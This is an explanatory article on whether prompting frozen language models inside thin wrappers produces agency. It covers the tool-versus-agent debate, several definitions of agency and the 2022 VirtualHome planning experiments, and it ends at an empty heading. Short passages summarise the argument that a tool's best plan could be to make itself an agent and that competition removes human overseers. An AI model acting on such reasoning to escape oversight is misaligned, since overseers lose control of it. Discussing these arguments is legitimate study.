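# Agency from prompting and thin wrappers around pretrained language models

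## Language models, prompts and the dispute over tools and agents

A language model agent is a computer program that uses a language model, a neural network for predicting text, to choose actions such as web searches, calls to a calculator or movements of a robot. In 2022 several research groups built early agents of this kind by writing instructions or worked examples for an existing language model and adding a program that carried out what the model wrote. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn more of a numerical reward, was a standard way to produce software that acts, but these groups did not use it on the language model itself.

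Some people concluded from the results that agency, roughly the capacity to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, is easy to produce once a system predicts well enough. Others answered that the agency came from the surrounding program or from the people who designed it. Understanding this disagreement requires some knowledge of how language models work and of an older dispute, which began in 2012, about whether advanced AI would act at all or merely advise.

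### Predicting the next token

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "so long and thanks for". The model in the example gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The model computes p(w | context), where w is a candidate token and the context is all the text before it.

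A program generates text by sampling from these probabilities. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. The token "all" occupies the first 0.44 of the interval, so a draw of 0.30 selects it, while a draw of 0.60 selects "the". The program then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce a sentence or a page. Once "all" is in the context, the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77.

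A program can also use the model's token probabilities to choose among sentences that somebody else has written. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence, and the program keeps the most probable sentence. One of the 2022 robots worked this way.

### Prompts, exemplars and chains of thought

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to continue. Prompting can produce answers because answers tend to follow questions in the model's training text. If the prompt is "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely after "Charles".

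This works less well for instructions. A base model, which has learned to predict text and has had no further training, may continue an instruction instead of following it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example from OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced another request in the same style, about the theory of gravity. This is a plausible continuation because such requests can appear in lists.

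Exemplars avoid much of this problem. An exemplar is a worked example in the prompt for the model to imitate, and a prompt with a few of them is called a few-shot prompt. A handful is usually enough. Jurafsky and Martin report that adding more brings diminishing returns and, more surprisingly, that exemplars with wrong answers can still improve performance. The main benefit seems to come from showing what the task is and what form the output should take. This matters for the later argument because it leaves open how much a model learns from a human-written example of acting, and how much the example only cues what the model has already learned.

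This effect is called in-context learning. Only the context and the network's temporary internal activity change, while the weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets, stay the same. Whatever the model picked up is lost when the conversation ends. A model is frozen if nobody changes its weights while building or running a system that uses it.

Chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from 2022, adds reasoning steps to the examples in the prompt. For a word problem about the total number of slices in two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, an ordinary example would give just the answer, 48. A chain-of-thought example first shows that 2 × 16 = 32 and 2 × 8 = 16, then adds them. The model tends to write out similar steps on new problems, and it gets more of the hard ones right.

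### From text to action

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook defines an agent as a language model that can act in the world by calling other programs. They hold that the only technical difference from an ordinary language model is that the tokens an agent can generate include actions. This is accurate for the network but leaves out the rest of the system. When a model writes SEARCH(Apple Remote), it only produces a short string of characters. Another program has to recognise the string, run the search, paste the result into the context and call the model again. Somebody also has to decide to allow searches and tell the model so in the prompt.

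The action space is the set of permitted actions. The scaffold is all the code and fixed text around the model, and a wrapper is a thin scaffold, often just a loop, a prompt and a few tool calls.

A text predictor fits into such a loop because it can take the form of a policy, the rule researchers use to describe an acting system. A policy gives the next action, or a probability for each action, from what has happened so far. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes this as π(a | c), where a is an action and c is the record of earlier observations and actions. A language model gives p(w | context), the probability of the next token w given the text so far. If that text records observations and actions, and the next few tokens spell out an action, then the model already has the form of a policy. Whether it is a good policy is an empirical question.

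### Five kinds of training

Prompting, unlike training, does not change a model's weights. In the dispute about 2022, people repeatedly disagree about what kind of training had been done and which part of the system had been trained.

- Pretraining has the network predict each next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and adjusts the weights after every error so that the right token becomes more probable. The product is a base model.
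- Supervised fine-tuning continues the same exercise on a smaller and more selective collection, typically instructions paired with good responses.
- Behaviour cloning trains a system to copy recorded actions, such as the movements of a robot arm under a human operator. It uses no reward signal; the target is whatever the demonstrator did.
- Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely if it earned a reward. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave their robot a reward of 1 when two out of three people who watched a video agreed that it had carried out the command, and 0 otherwise.
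- Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes its reward from people's preferences between answers. Raters compare two responses to one prompt, and the training shifts the language model towards the kind they chose.

A system's components can have different training histories. The robot just mentioned had a frozen language model and separately trained movement routines.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

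The older dispute began with a charity review. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had received repeated requests to assess the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), declined to recommend it. One of his objections was that the institute took for granted that such a machine would be an agent.

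Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. In his account, tools and agents differ in one step of a program. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while an agent executes A. Programmers of nearly all existing software could choose the summarising version, so Karnofsky thought that tools should be the "default picture" of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that matches or exceeds people in every area. He also thought tools were far safer, because they have no overarching aim that misleading the user could serve.

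Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a tool might need to gather data, which is already a kind of acting. He suggested allowing it a fixed set of safe and simple actions, such as calls to Google's API, and granting more autonomy as experience justified it. That description would have fit several language model agents ten years later. He also anticipated the objection that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He accepted that they might, but argued that anyone so reckless was unlikely to apply the institute's theories of safe design, so the remedy was security measures against such projects.

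Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered within months. He argued that a program that shows someone a plan has to model the user, predict consequences, search a space of plans too large to check, and then explain its choice, even though the task sounds easy when described in English. Explaining the choice is itself hard. If a user asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a search tree with billions of move sequences. Yudkowsky also denied that software mostly advises. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He argued that people have a skewed sample because they notice the software that requires their input.

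The essayist Gwern took the attack further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Part of the case is economic, and it rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If human review takes up a fraction h of the time a process needs, then speeding up everything else, without limit, makes the process at most 1/h times faster. A trading firm whose human overseers account for half the delay can never more than double its speed while they stay. A rival that removes them can. Gwern's other claim was that agents would be *more intelligent*, as well as more useful. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard problem and when to consult an outside database should give better answers than one that cannot. And an agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so it should never do worse. (That last step needs the agent to have learned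 when declining is wise, a condition that Gwern grants.)

A shorter forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes a way for tools to become agents without competitive pressure. For almost any goal, the best plan a powerful tool could find might be to turn itself into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a tool with a finite task and an order to stop would not do this. The reply was that an order to stop after suggesting a plan does not limit what the plan contains.

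The economic argument has held up best. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion from eleven years after Karnofsky's review, one contributor credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing systems that generate text on request, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could.

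But Gwern had expected the agents to come from reinforcement learning. In a later note in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern writes that the worry about agent-like planning arising inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, proved able to imitate agents after being trained only in prediction. Gwern also classes imitation as a form of reinforcement learning. Under that definition, "no reinforcement learning" would mean rather little, but the definition is unusual. Yao and colleagues, for example, treat imitation and reinforcement learning as different methods.

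### The systems of 2022

Over ten months of 2022, researchers and programmers found that a language model, given the right prompt and a program to act on its output, could handle much of the decision-making in a system that takes actions.

- January: Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, prompted frozen models to write step-by-step plans for household tasks in a simulated home.
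- April: Ahn and colleagues presented SayCan, in which a language model helped a kitchen robot choose among skills, separately built routines for short physical tasks.
- May: Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, described a router, a component that decides which tool or model should handle an input.
- July: a robotics project called Inner Monologue fed written reports of what had happened back into the language model's prompt.
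- October: Yao and colleagues released ReAct, which prompts a model to mix written reasoning with actions.
- October: Harrison Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, dates the first public code of LangChain, a library for building wrappers, to this month. The podcast Latent Space dates its agent feature to November.

Karnofsky's two-step scheme fits these systems well, though not in the way he hoped. A language model that writes text for a person to read is a tool. A wrapper sends the text to a search engine or a robot instead, which replaces the summarising step with the executing one. Any programmer can add the execution step that another left out, and with a language model this may take an afternoon.

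The first step fits less well. A language model continues the text rather than calculating which action would maximise P, so it writes a good action only if a good action would probably come next in that kind of text.

Agency in these systems certainly depended on human effort as well as strong prediction. People wrote the exemplars that Yao and colleagues put in their prompts, recording their own thoughts and actions as they solved sample tasks. Ahn and colleagues trained their robot's skills by behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning before a language model chose among them. Such effort was not sufficient by itself, since Huang and colleagues got plausible household plans only from the larger models.

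## What counts as agency in a system that acts

People who argue about the 2022 systems often mean different things by "agency". An engineer may mean only that a program selects actions. Others mean that it pursues a goal, or that the goal is its own. The same wrapper can have agency in one of these senses and lack it in another, so agreeing on a definition would settle part of the dispute. People would still disagree about whether they are describing the network, a character in the text that the network produces, or the whole program.

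### A rule that selects actions

In the engineering sense, an agent is anything that runs a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also define agency broadly, as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

The policy does not have to be good. A program that types the same search query forever has a policy. So does a program that rolls a die to pick one of six queries, since π(a | c) is 1/6 for each query regardless of what happened before. Engineers find such a broad term useful because they need a name for the part that selects actions before they know whether it works. But in this sense, a language model becomes part of an agent as soon as someone connects its output to a tool, and it is undisputed that people did this in 2022.

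### Behaviour that depends on its effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter test. It counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

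In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The probability of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 if the mouse heads right, and 0.30 if it heads left. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that then learns to head left counts as an agent.

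The mouse needs some way to find out about the change, such as repeated trials. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, without warning, the mouse's failure to respond is no evidence against its agency.

A policy learned by reinforcement learning usually stops changing when training ends, so it fails this requirement on its own. The policy together with its training process meets it, because training in an altered world would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues accept this awkward consequence and regard it as an insight into how simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

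A frozen language model is harder to classify, because its behaviour can change while its weights do not. Suppose a search tool starts to accept only single words. If a user mentions this in the prompt, or error messages build up in the context, a capable model may produce shorter queries. Kenton and colleagues note that natural language is an easy way to inform a human of such a change, and it is just as easy with a language model. One can describe the result as a new policy or as the old policy applied to new text. Either way, an experimenter can check whether the queries change so that they still find the answer.

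### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging a system by how best to predict it. An observer can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits (the physical stance), from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or by assuming that it wants to win and will act accordingly (the intentional stance). If assuming goals lets the observer predict a system well, the system is an agent in Dennett's sense.

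In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung compares a chess program with a pocket calculator. It helps to suppose that the chess program is trying to capture the queen, but supposing that the calculator is trying to get its sums right adds nothing, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* makes a similar point about a blender. Nobody would say that it "wants" to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, talk of goals would start to be useful, regardless of its internal workings.

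This approach has a problem, because any behaviour fits some goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point to an old result about inferring rewards from actions, which is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. One could also credit a rock with the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. So assuming a goal has to predict behaviour better than some simpler description does, and people can disagree about how much better. Kenton and colleagues add that a method that looks only at what a system actually does could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent.

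Some philosophers think prediction is the wrong test for agency. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts instrumentalist accounts, which rest on patterns of behaviour, with accounts that require real internal representations of goals and of ways to reach them. On the second kind of account, a search loop that behaves exactly as if it were looking for an answer might still not be an agent.

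### Goals of one's own

In everyday use, "agency" means more than this. People expect an agent to want roughly the same things from day to day, and to keep wanting them when the last instruction is no longer in view. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and suggests that people may ascribe it more readily to systems that pursue coherent goals across many environments.

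Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers wrongly assume language model agents are normal agents. These systems inherit the faults of their underlying models, including invented facts, unpredictability and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Adding memory and tools does not, in their view, make such a system a normal agent.

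A system can have a stable goal without having a goal of its own. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees for years, but the goal belongs to whoever set the dial. *Transforming Agency* (2024) argues that language models are not autonomous agents, partly because they do not generate their own norms or goals. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a model's apparent intentionality (the way its words are about things) derives from people, that the model does not own its outputs as commitments, and that the random draw in sampling is not a choice.

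Keshet is right about the random draw, but the draw matters less than the paper's title suggests. A program can skip it by always taking the most probable token, and the system may pursue its task about as well. Any resemblance to choosing comes from how the probabilities depend on the context. Keshet is also asking about moral responsibility, which is a much stricter standard than most participants in the dispute about prompting had in mind.

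### Learning what leads to what

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) bases agency on a system's history. On this account, a system is an agent only if it selects outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

Butlin illustrates this with a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

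R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. Suppose a move earns nothing now but leads to a position worth an estimated 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for the move is 4, the expression comes to 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the program raises its estimate. Credit travels backwards in this way from a reward to the moves that made it possible.

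An image classifier doesn't learn to exploit the effect of its outputs on its later inputs, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin puts GPT-3 in the same category, because during pretraining its guess about one word did not affect the text it saw afterwards. When people generate text with such a model, its outputs do affect its later inputs, but it was never trained to exploit this.

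Butlin defends an odd result of the theory. If someone used supervised learning to copy every move of the Atari player, the copy would not be an agent even if it behaved identically. Butlin also counts the original as an agent after its weights are frozen. Kenton and colleagues do not, because their test is whether the system would still adapt, whereas Butlin's is why it produces the outputs it does. Butlin's approach seems better suited to explaining a system than to predicting it, since it classifies the copy and the original differently even though they behave the same.

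By 2024 Butlin had become somewhat more willing to count language models as agents. According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's later paper treats a basic chatbot as a borderline case of agency that depends on how systematic its in-context learning is. Systems that store memories, reflect on them and consult a list of goals do qualify as agents. Butlin still doubts that such systems have desires, partly because designers set their goals and the systems never revise them through reflection.

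Dung prefers to describe agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is aiming for certain states in many situations and restoring them after a disturbance.
- Autonomy is operating without somebody else's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on learning more than on what designers built in.
- Efficacy is affecting the world without an intermediary.
- Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time, with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.
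- Intentionality is acting for reasons that the system can reflect on.

A bare language model lacks autonomy, because it does nothing until someone prompts it, and efficacy, because it only produces text. A wrapper can add these two properties most easily. A loop prompts the model again without waiting for a person, and a tool call turns the model's text into an action. Goal-directedness is harder to add, and Dung treats a minimum of it as a condition for all the other properties. A robot that chose its movements at random might move and knock things over without help, but it would not be an agent because its movements would serve no goal.

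### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues think no definition will settle such cases by itself. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a separate choice before applying each one, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

A system's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick could be part of the system or part of the surroundings. An artificial agent built on a neural network could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Whether a system counts as adaptive also depends on how we look at it. A fixed policy can look adaptive because it responds differently to different inputs, or look like a fixed rule because it always responds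 the same way to the same input.

Much of the disagreement so far comes from drawing the system's boundary in different places. Kenton and colleagues count a frozen policy as an agent only when the system also includes the policy's training. They say that their procedure can find different decisions and goals if a researcher includes different variables in the model.

Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their argument is philosophical, doesn't formally define a frame, and leaves open how to choose one. There are often good reasons to prefer one frame over another. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if a better language model replaces the current one should draw a boundary around the model. Kenton and colleagues advise using variables that researchers care about and know how to measure and change, which rules out many silly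 frames.

### The model, the character and the whole system

There are at least three sensible places to draw the boundary of a language model agent: around the model alone, around the character that the text describes, such as a helpful researcher looking for an answer, or around the whole system, including the model, its scaffold and its stored text. The question is still open, and a recent book, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), has a section on whether to study the model, the system or the environment.

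The best-known case for separating the model from the character is a September 2022 essay on simulators. The pseudonymous author janus wrote it at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The essay describes GPT as a simulator, a rule that carries a situation forward one step at a time, much as the laws of physics do. Those laws govern both people with plans and rocks rolling downhill, but have no plans themselves. Janus argued that GPT is likewise not an agent, though a prompt can condition it to simulate one.

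A model given the opening of a story about a smuggler may produce a scheme involving bribes and a visa. With a different opening, the same weights will produce a customs officer's scheme for stopping the smuggler. The model can also write both characters into one scene. It may have an ambitious villain fail through arrogance because stories often go that way, even though the villain wants to succeed. In reinforcement learning, researchers could usually treat the policy and the agent as one thing, but GPT is a single policy that can produce many agents. janus generalised this into the thesis that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own capability.

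One of several objections from readers drew on Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write the product followed by its factors, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factor it, which is much harder. The model may therefore become more capable than the people it imitates. Another reader objected that calling every such network a simulator doesn't show what training has produced inside it, and that researchers have to examine the network to find out.

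Both objections are fair, but they don't refute a modest reading of the essay. On that reading, the text evolves and the model supplies the rule by which it changes. This doesn't imply that the network contains a miniature world. The picture fits base models best. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may make a model produce one character much more reliably than others, and janus regarded the effects of such training as a subject for further work.

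Soon after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that the model might be an engine for driving many agents, and that people should perhaps assess those larger systems for agency. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) do so in *AI Wellbeing*, where their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each of its 25 inhabitants consists of a language model plus files that record beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary English. The program gathers the relevant entries, prompts the model for the inhabitant's next action, and carries it out. One inhabitant, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event. That goal was stored in a text file, so deleting the entry would remove it from the system without changing the model's weights.

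A commenter on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* gave a simpler illustration. A pocket calculator by itself is obviously a tool. But somebody could build it into a larger machine that works to bring about some state of the world, and the machine as a whole would not be a tool, even though the calculator inside had not changed. The commenter thought that most pretrained language models were tool-like, as the calculator is, and that a prompt could be enough to produce a system that was not.

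The example shows why "a language model is just a tool" and "this program is an agent" can both be true, but not how much each part contributes. A calculator in a goal-seeking machine does arithmetic while some other part picks the goal and the next step. In a thin wrapper, the language model picks the next step, and there may be little else in the program that could. One way to find out how much the model matters is to replace it with something useless.

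### Five cases

A thermostat runs a policy, since it reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. It fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process pass together, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Supposing that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour, but barely better than a one-line description of the switch.

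A written plan may contain far more intelligence than a thermostat, but it does not observe or act. A page of instructions for finding and buying the cheapest train ticket to a meeting only describes a policy until somebody carries it out. If the fares change, the page stays the same, though its author would have written different instructions for the new fares. The plans that language models print on a screen are also only descriptions until somebody acts on them.

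A person who follows the plan is an agent in all four senses. If the station is closed, most people will find another one, because they understand what the ticket is for. Someone who follows the instructions exactly and then gives up is still an agent, but perhaps their goal is to finish the errand, while the goal of reaching the meeting belongs to whoever wrote the plan.

A language model in a loop with a search tool, asked to find the same ticket, runs a policy. It can pass Kenton and colleagues' test to the extent that information about a change reaches its context and it responds sensibly, which varies by model and has to be measured. During the task, one can often predict its next query better from the description "it is looking for a cheap ticket" than from anything one could work out from the weights. But the goal came from the prompt, and a different prompt would replace it. A base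 model in this loop is not an agent on Butlin's 2022 account, and is probably a borderline case on the later one.

The last case, a version of Dung's random robot, keeps the loop, the search tool and the prompt, but replaces the model with a program that emits random text. The system still formally has a policy, which gives every string the same probability whatever the search results were. Nearly all of its output will be gibberish that the tool rejects, and the occasional valid query will have nothing to do with trains. Changing the tool would not alter how the program behaves, and supposing that it wants a ticket does not help predict what it will do.

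The last two cases use the same scaffold, so any goal-directedness in the ticket search depended on the model. It also depended on the loop, because without one the model can only write another plan.

| Case | Runs a policy | Would adapt if its effects changed | Goals help predict it | Stable goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Not alone; yes with its designers | Barely | No |
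| Written plan that nobody carries out | No | Not alone; yes with its author | No | No |
| Person following the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model in a loop with a search tool | Yes | Partly, if the change shows in the context | Often, within one task | No |
| Random text generator in the same loop | Yes | No | No | No |

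## Plans written by a prompted model: the household experiments of January 2022

In the first of the 2022 experiments, Huang and colleagues tested whether a language model had already learned enough from text to break a task such as "make breakfast" into steps such as "open fridge", without further training. They had models write plans, then tried to run the plans in a simulator. The largest models could usually write a sensible plan, but the simulator could run very few of these plans as written, so much of the work went into making them executable.

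### The simulated home

The simulator, VirtualHome, represents an activity as a list of steps. Each step combines one of 42 basic actions, such as walking, grabbing or switching on, with the objects involved. In an earlier project, online workers had written 2,821 entries for it, covering 292 tasks. Huang and colleagues set aside 88 of these tasks for testing and kept the other 204, with their human-written plans, as a demonstration set.

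The researchers scored plans separately for executability and correctness. A plan to wander around the house is easy to run but accomplishes nothing, while good instructions in ordinary English may be impossible for the simulator to parse. A plan was executable if VirtualHome could parse every step and every step was possible when its turn came. For example, a plan had to open the fridge before taking milk out of it. For correctness, ten people read the plans and answered yes or no to whether the steps would complete the task. They did not know which plans came from people and which from models, and they never saw the plans run, so they could accept one that the simulator would reject.

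### From one example to a finished plan

In the plain version of the method, the prompt contained one example task with its plan, followed by the name of a new task. GPT-3 or Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, then continued the text. A program could sample several complete plans and keep the one whose tokens had the highest average log probability.

The full method built the plan one step at a time and used a second, smaller language model to replace each phrase with a step that VirtualHome allowed. There were 47,522 allowed steps, one for each permitted combination of action and object. The second model converted a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

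"Get glass of milk" was one of the test tasks. The program first looked for the demonstration task with the most similar name and put it in the prompt with its plan. GPT-3 then wrote one or more candidate phrases for the next step, and the program gave each allowed step *a* the score

max over â of [C(f(â), f(a)) + β · P(â)].

Here â is a phrase generated by GPT-3, f gives the embedding of a phrase, C is cosine similarity, P(â) is the average log probability of the phrase's tokens, and β is a weight of 0.3. The first term favours allowed steps close in meaning to GPT-3's phrase, and the second favours phrases to which GPT-3 assigned a high probability.

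In an example with invented numbers, the plan so far is "walk to kitchen" and "open fridge", and GPT-3 writes two candidates for the third step. "Take out the milk" has P = −0.5 and a similarity of 0.80 to the allowed step "grab milk", so "grab milk" scores 0.80 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.65. "Pour a glass of milk" has P = −1.5 and a similarity of 0.85 to "pour milk into cup", so that step scores 0.85 + 0.3 × (−1.5) = 0.40. The program chooses "grab milk", even though the other pair was closer in meaning, because GPT-3 assigned a much higher probability to "Take out the milk" as the next step.

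The program then adds "grab milk" to the prompt, so GPT-3 continues from the allowed wording rather than its own when it writes the fourth step. The plan ends when most of the new candidates are empty or the best score falls below a threshold.

The formula doesn't check whether the fridge is open. A step is allowed if VirtualHome recognises the action and the object, so a plan that leaves out "open fridge" can fail even though every step in it is allowed.

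### Sensible plans and executable plans

| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 70.1% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, plain | 39.4% | 29.3% |
| Codex 12B, plain | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, plain | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| Codex 12B, full method | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, full method | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 66.1% | 64.9% |

(The figures after the names give the number of weights in billions.)

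The judges accepted more of GPT-3's plain plans than of the human ones, but the difference could easily be chance, because the standard errors were 6.4 and 5.4 percentage points. The human writers were also at a disadvantage because they had to assemble their plans from VirtualHome's fixed actions in a graphical editor, while GPT-3 could write anything. One person's plan for styling hair, for example, consists mostly of finding, washing and squeezing a towel.

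The plans for washing dirty dishes show why so few of GPT-3's plans could run in VirtualHome. A person wrote a plan with 26 steps, from finding a sponge to switching off the tap. GPT-3 on its own wrote five steps: walk to the kitchen, walk to the sink, wash the dishes, dry them and put them away. A person could follow this plan, but VirtualHome couldn't run it because it has no action for drying. With the full method, GPT-3 wrote a plan that ended after switching on the tap and picking up a plate.

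With GPT-3, the full method raised executability from 7.8% to 73.1% but lowered correctness from 77.9% to 66.1%. With Codex, executability rose by about 60 points, slightly less than GPT-3's 65, and correctness fell by about 10. Huang and colleagues attributed the lost correctness to two main problems. The second model was bad at finding a single allowed step for a compound instruction such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". Plans also ended too early, partly because VirtualHome lacked some of the necessary actions or objects. Some plans carried out a different task, such as one for hanging pictures that put keys on a hanger.

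Removing the method's three parts one at a time showed that each part raised executability. Without the mapping to allowed steps, executability fell from 78.6% to 31.5% for Codex and from 73.1% to 36.0% for GPT-3. With a fixed example instead of the most similar one, it fell to 50.9% and 60.8%. When the mapped steps were not fed back into the prompt, it fell to 55.2% and 40.1%. The gain for Codex can't be explained by shorter plans, which are easier to run, because its plans averaged about seven steps with or without the full method.

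The last row shows a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on the demonstration set. Its scores came close to those of the full method with a model 13 times larger, and its plans overlapped more with human-written plans, at 34.1% against 24.1%. Prompting avoided the need to train a model, but it had no clear advantage in the quality of the plans.

### Copying the example

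GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, scored far higher than GPT-3 on executability alone because it often ignored the task and repeated the example plan in the prompt. A valid example plan for using a computer is still executable when the task is to brush one's teeth.

The copying showed up in a measure of overlap with human-written plans, which divides the length of the longest sequence of steps that two plans share in the same order by the length of the longer plan. GPT-2's best version scored 7.8%, while plain GPT-3 scored 17.8%. GPT-2 also sometimes just reworded the task. Its whole plan for "go to sleep", for example, was "go to bed". Judges occasionally accepted such plans, so even GPT-2's low correctness score was probably too high.

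Larger models had this problem less severely, but a random selection of plans in the paper's appendix shows that they had it too. One of the fixed examples was a plan for reading a book: walk to the home office, find a novel, pick it up, sit on a chair and read. Plain GPT-3 repeated this plan word for word for "walk to room", and again for "tale off shoes", a misspelt task name. Its plan for vacuuming involved finding the vacuum cleaner and then sitting on a chair. With the full method, several plans followed the pattern "find, turn to, point at, wash", including one that involved washing the shoes when the task was to put them on. That pattern probably came from the demonstration set, which contained very similar plans that people had written for other tasks.

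A model can produce a plausible plan by copying from its examples, so such a plan is not always evidence that the model worked out how to do the task. But copying cannot explain most of GPT-3's success. Its plan for putting away groceries, for example, was to open the refrigerator, take items out of the way and move on to the cabinets, and none of these steps appears in the fixed examples.

### What "zero-shot" meant

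In work on prompting, "zero-shot" usually means that the prompt contains no examples. By that standard the title *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* is wrong and "one-shot" would be more accurate, since even the plain version of the method put one example in every prompt.

Huang and colleagues used "zero-shot" in a different sense, to mean that they did not train the model to plan or to use VirtualHome. Both language models stayed frozen, and the test tasks were not in the demonstration set. This use is reasonable, and the experiment supports the claim that the weights already contained useful knowledge about household tasks.

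The full method did not train the model's weights, but the system around them drew on a fair amount of human work. It had access to 204 tasks with human-written plans and searched them for the best example each time. Huang and colleagues call this "weak supervision" and describe it as something to use when a dataset is available. In their comparison, choosing the example well raised executability by 28 points for Codex and 12 for GPT-3. They also tried many sampling settings and selected the best run of each method by its executability and its overlap with human plans.

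### Whether this was acting

The language model received no observations, so it wrote the plan without knowing what was in the home, where anything was or whether the previous step had worked. After each step, the wording of the chosen action was added to the prompt, but not its result. Huang and colleagues compared this to how people had written the original plans, by imagining a home instead of looking at one. They noted that the method could not handle a task such as stacking two plates to the right of a cup, because a plan could not specify which plate to use.

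The plans also depended on something else to carry out steps such as "grab cup". The VirtualHome simulator did this in the experiment. A physical robot would have needed a controller to find the cup, move an arm to it and close a gripper, and the experiment did not test whether a language model could help with any of that.

The system had a policy in the engineering sense, since it chose each action from the record of earlier ones. But it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If somebody moved the milk to a cupboard, the plan would still lead to the fridge, and the model would never receive an error message that could change it. Huang and colleagues ruled out repeated attempts, which might have helped, because trial and error would have given the method extra information about the environment.

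These experiments are therefore better described as planning than acting. They are good evidence that a model trained on text can often supply a sensible order of steps, which earlier systems had needed detailed instructions or demonstrations to learn. They are weak evidence that such a model needs little added to it to act as an agent. Later robots added what was missing, starting with SayCan's estimates of which skills were likely to succeed.

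### Prompted robots by late 2026

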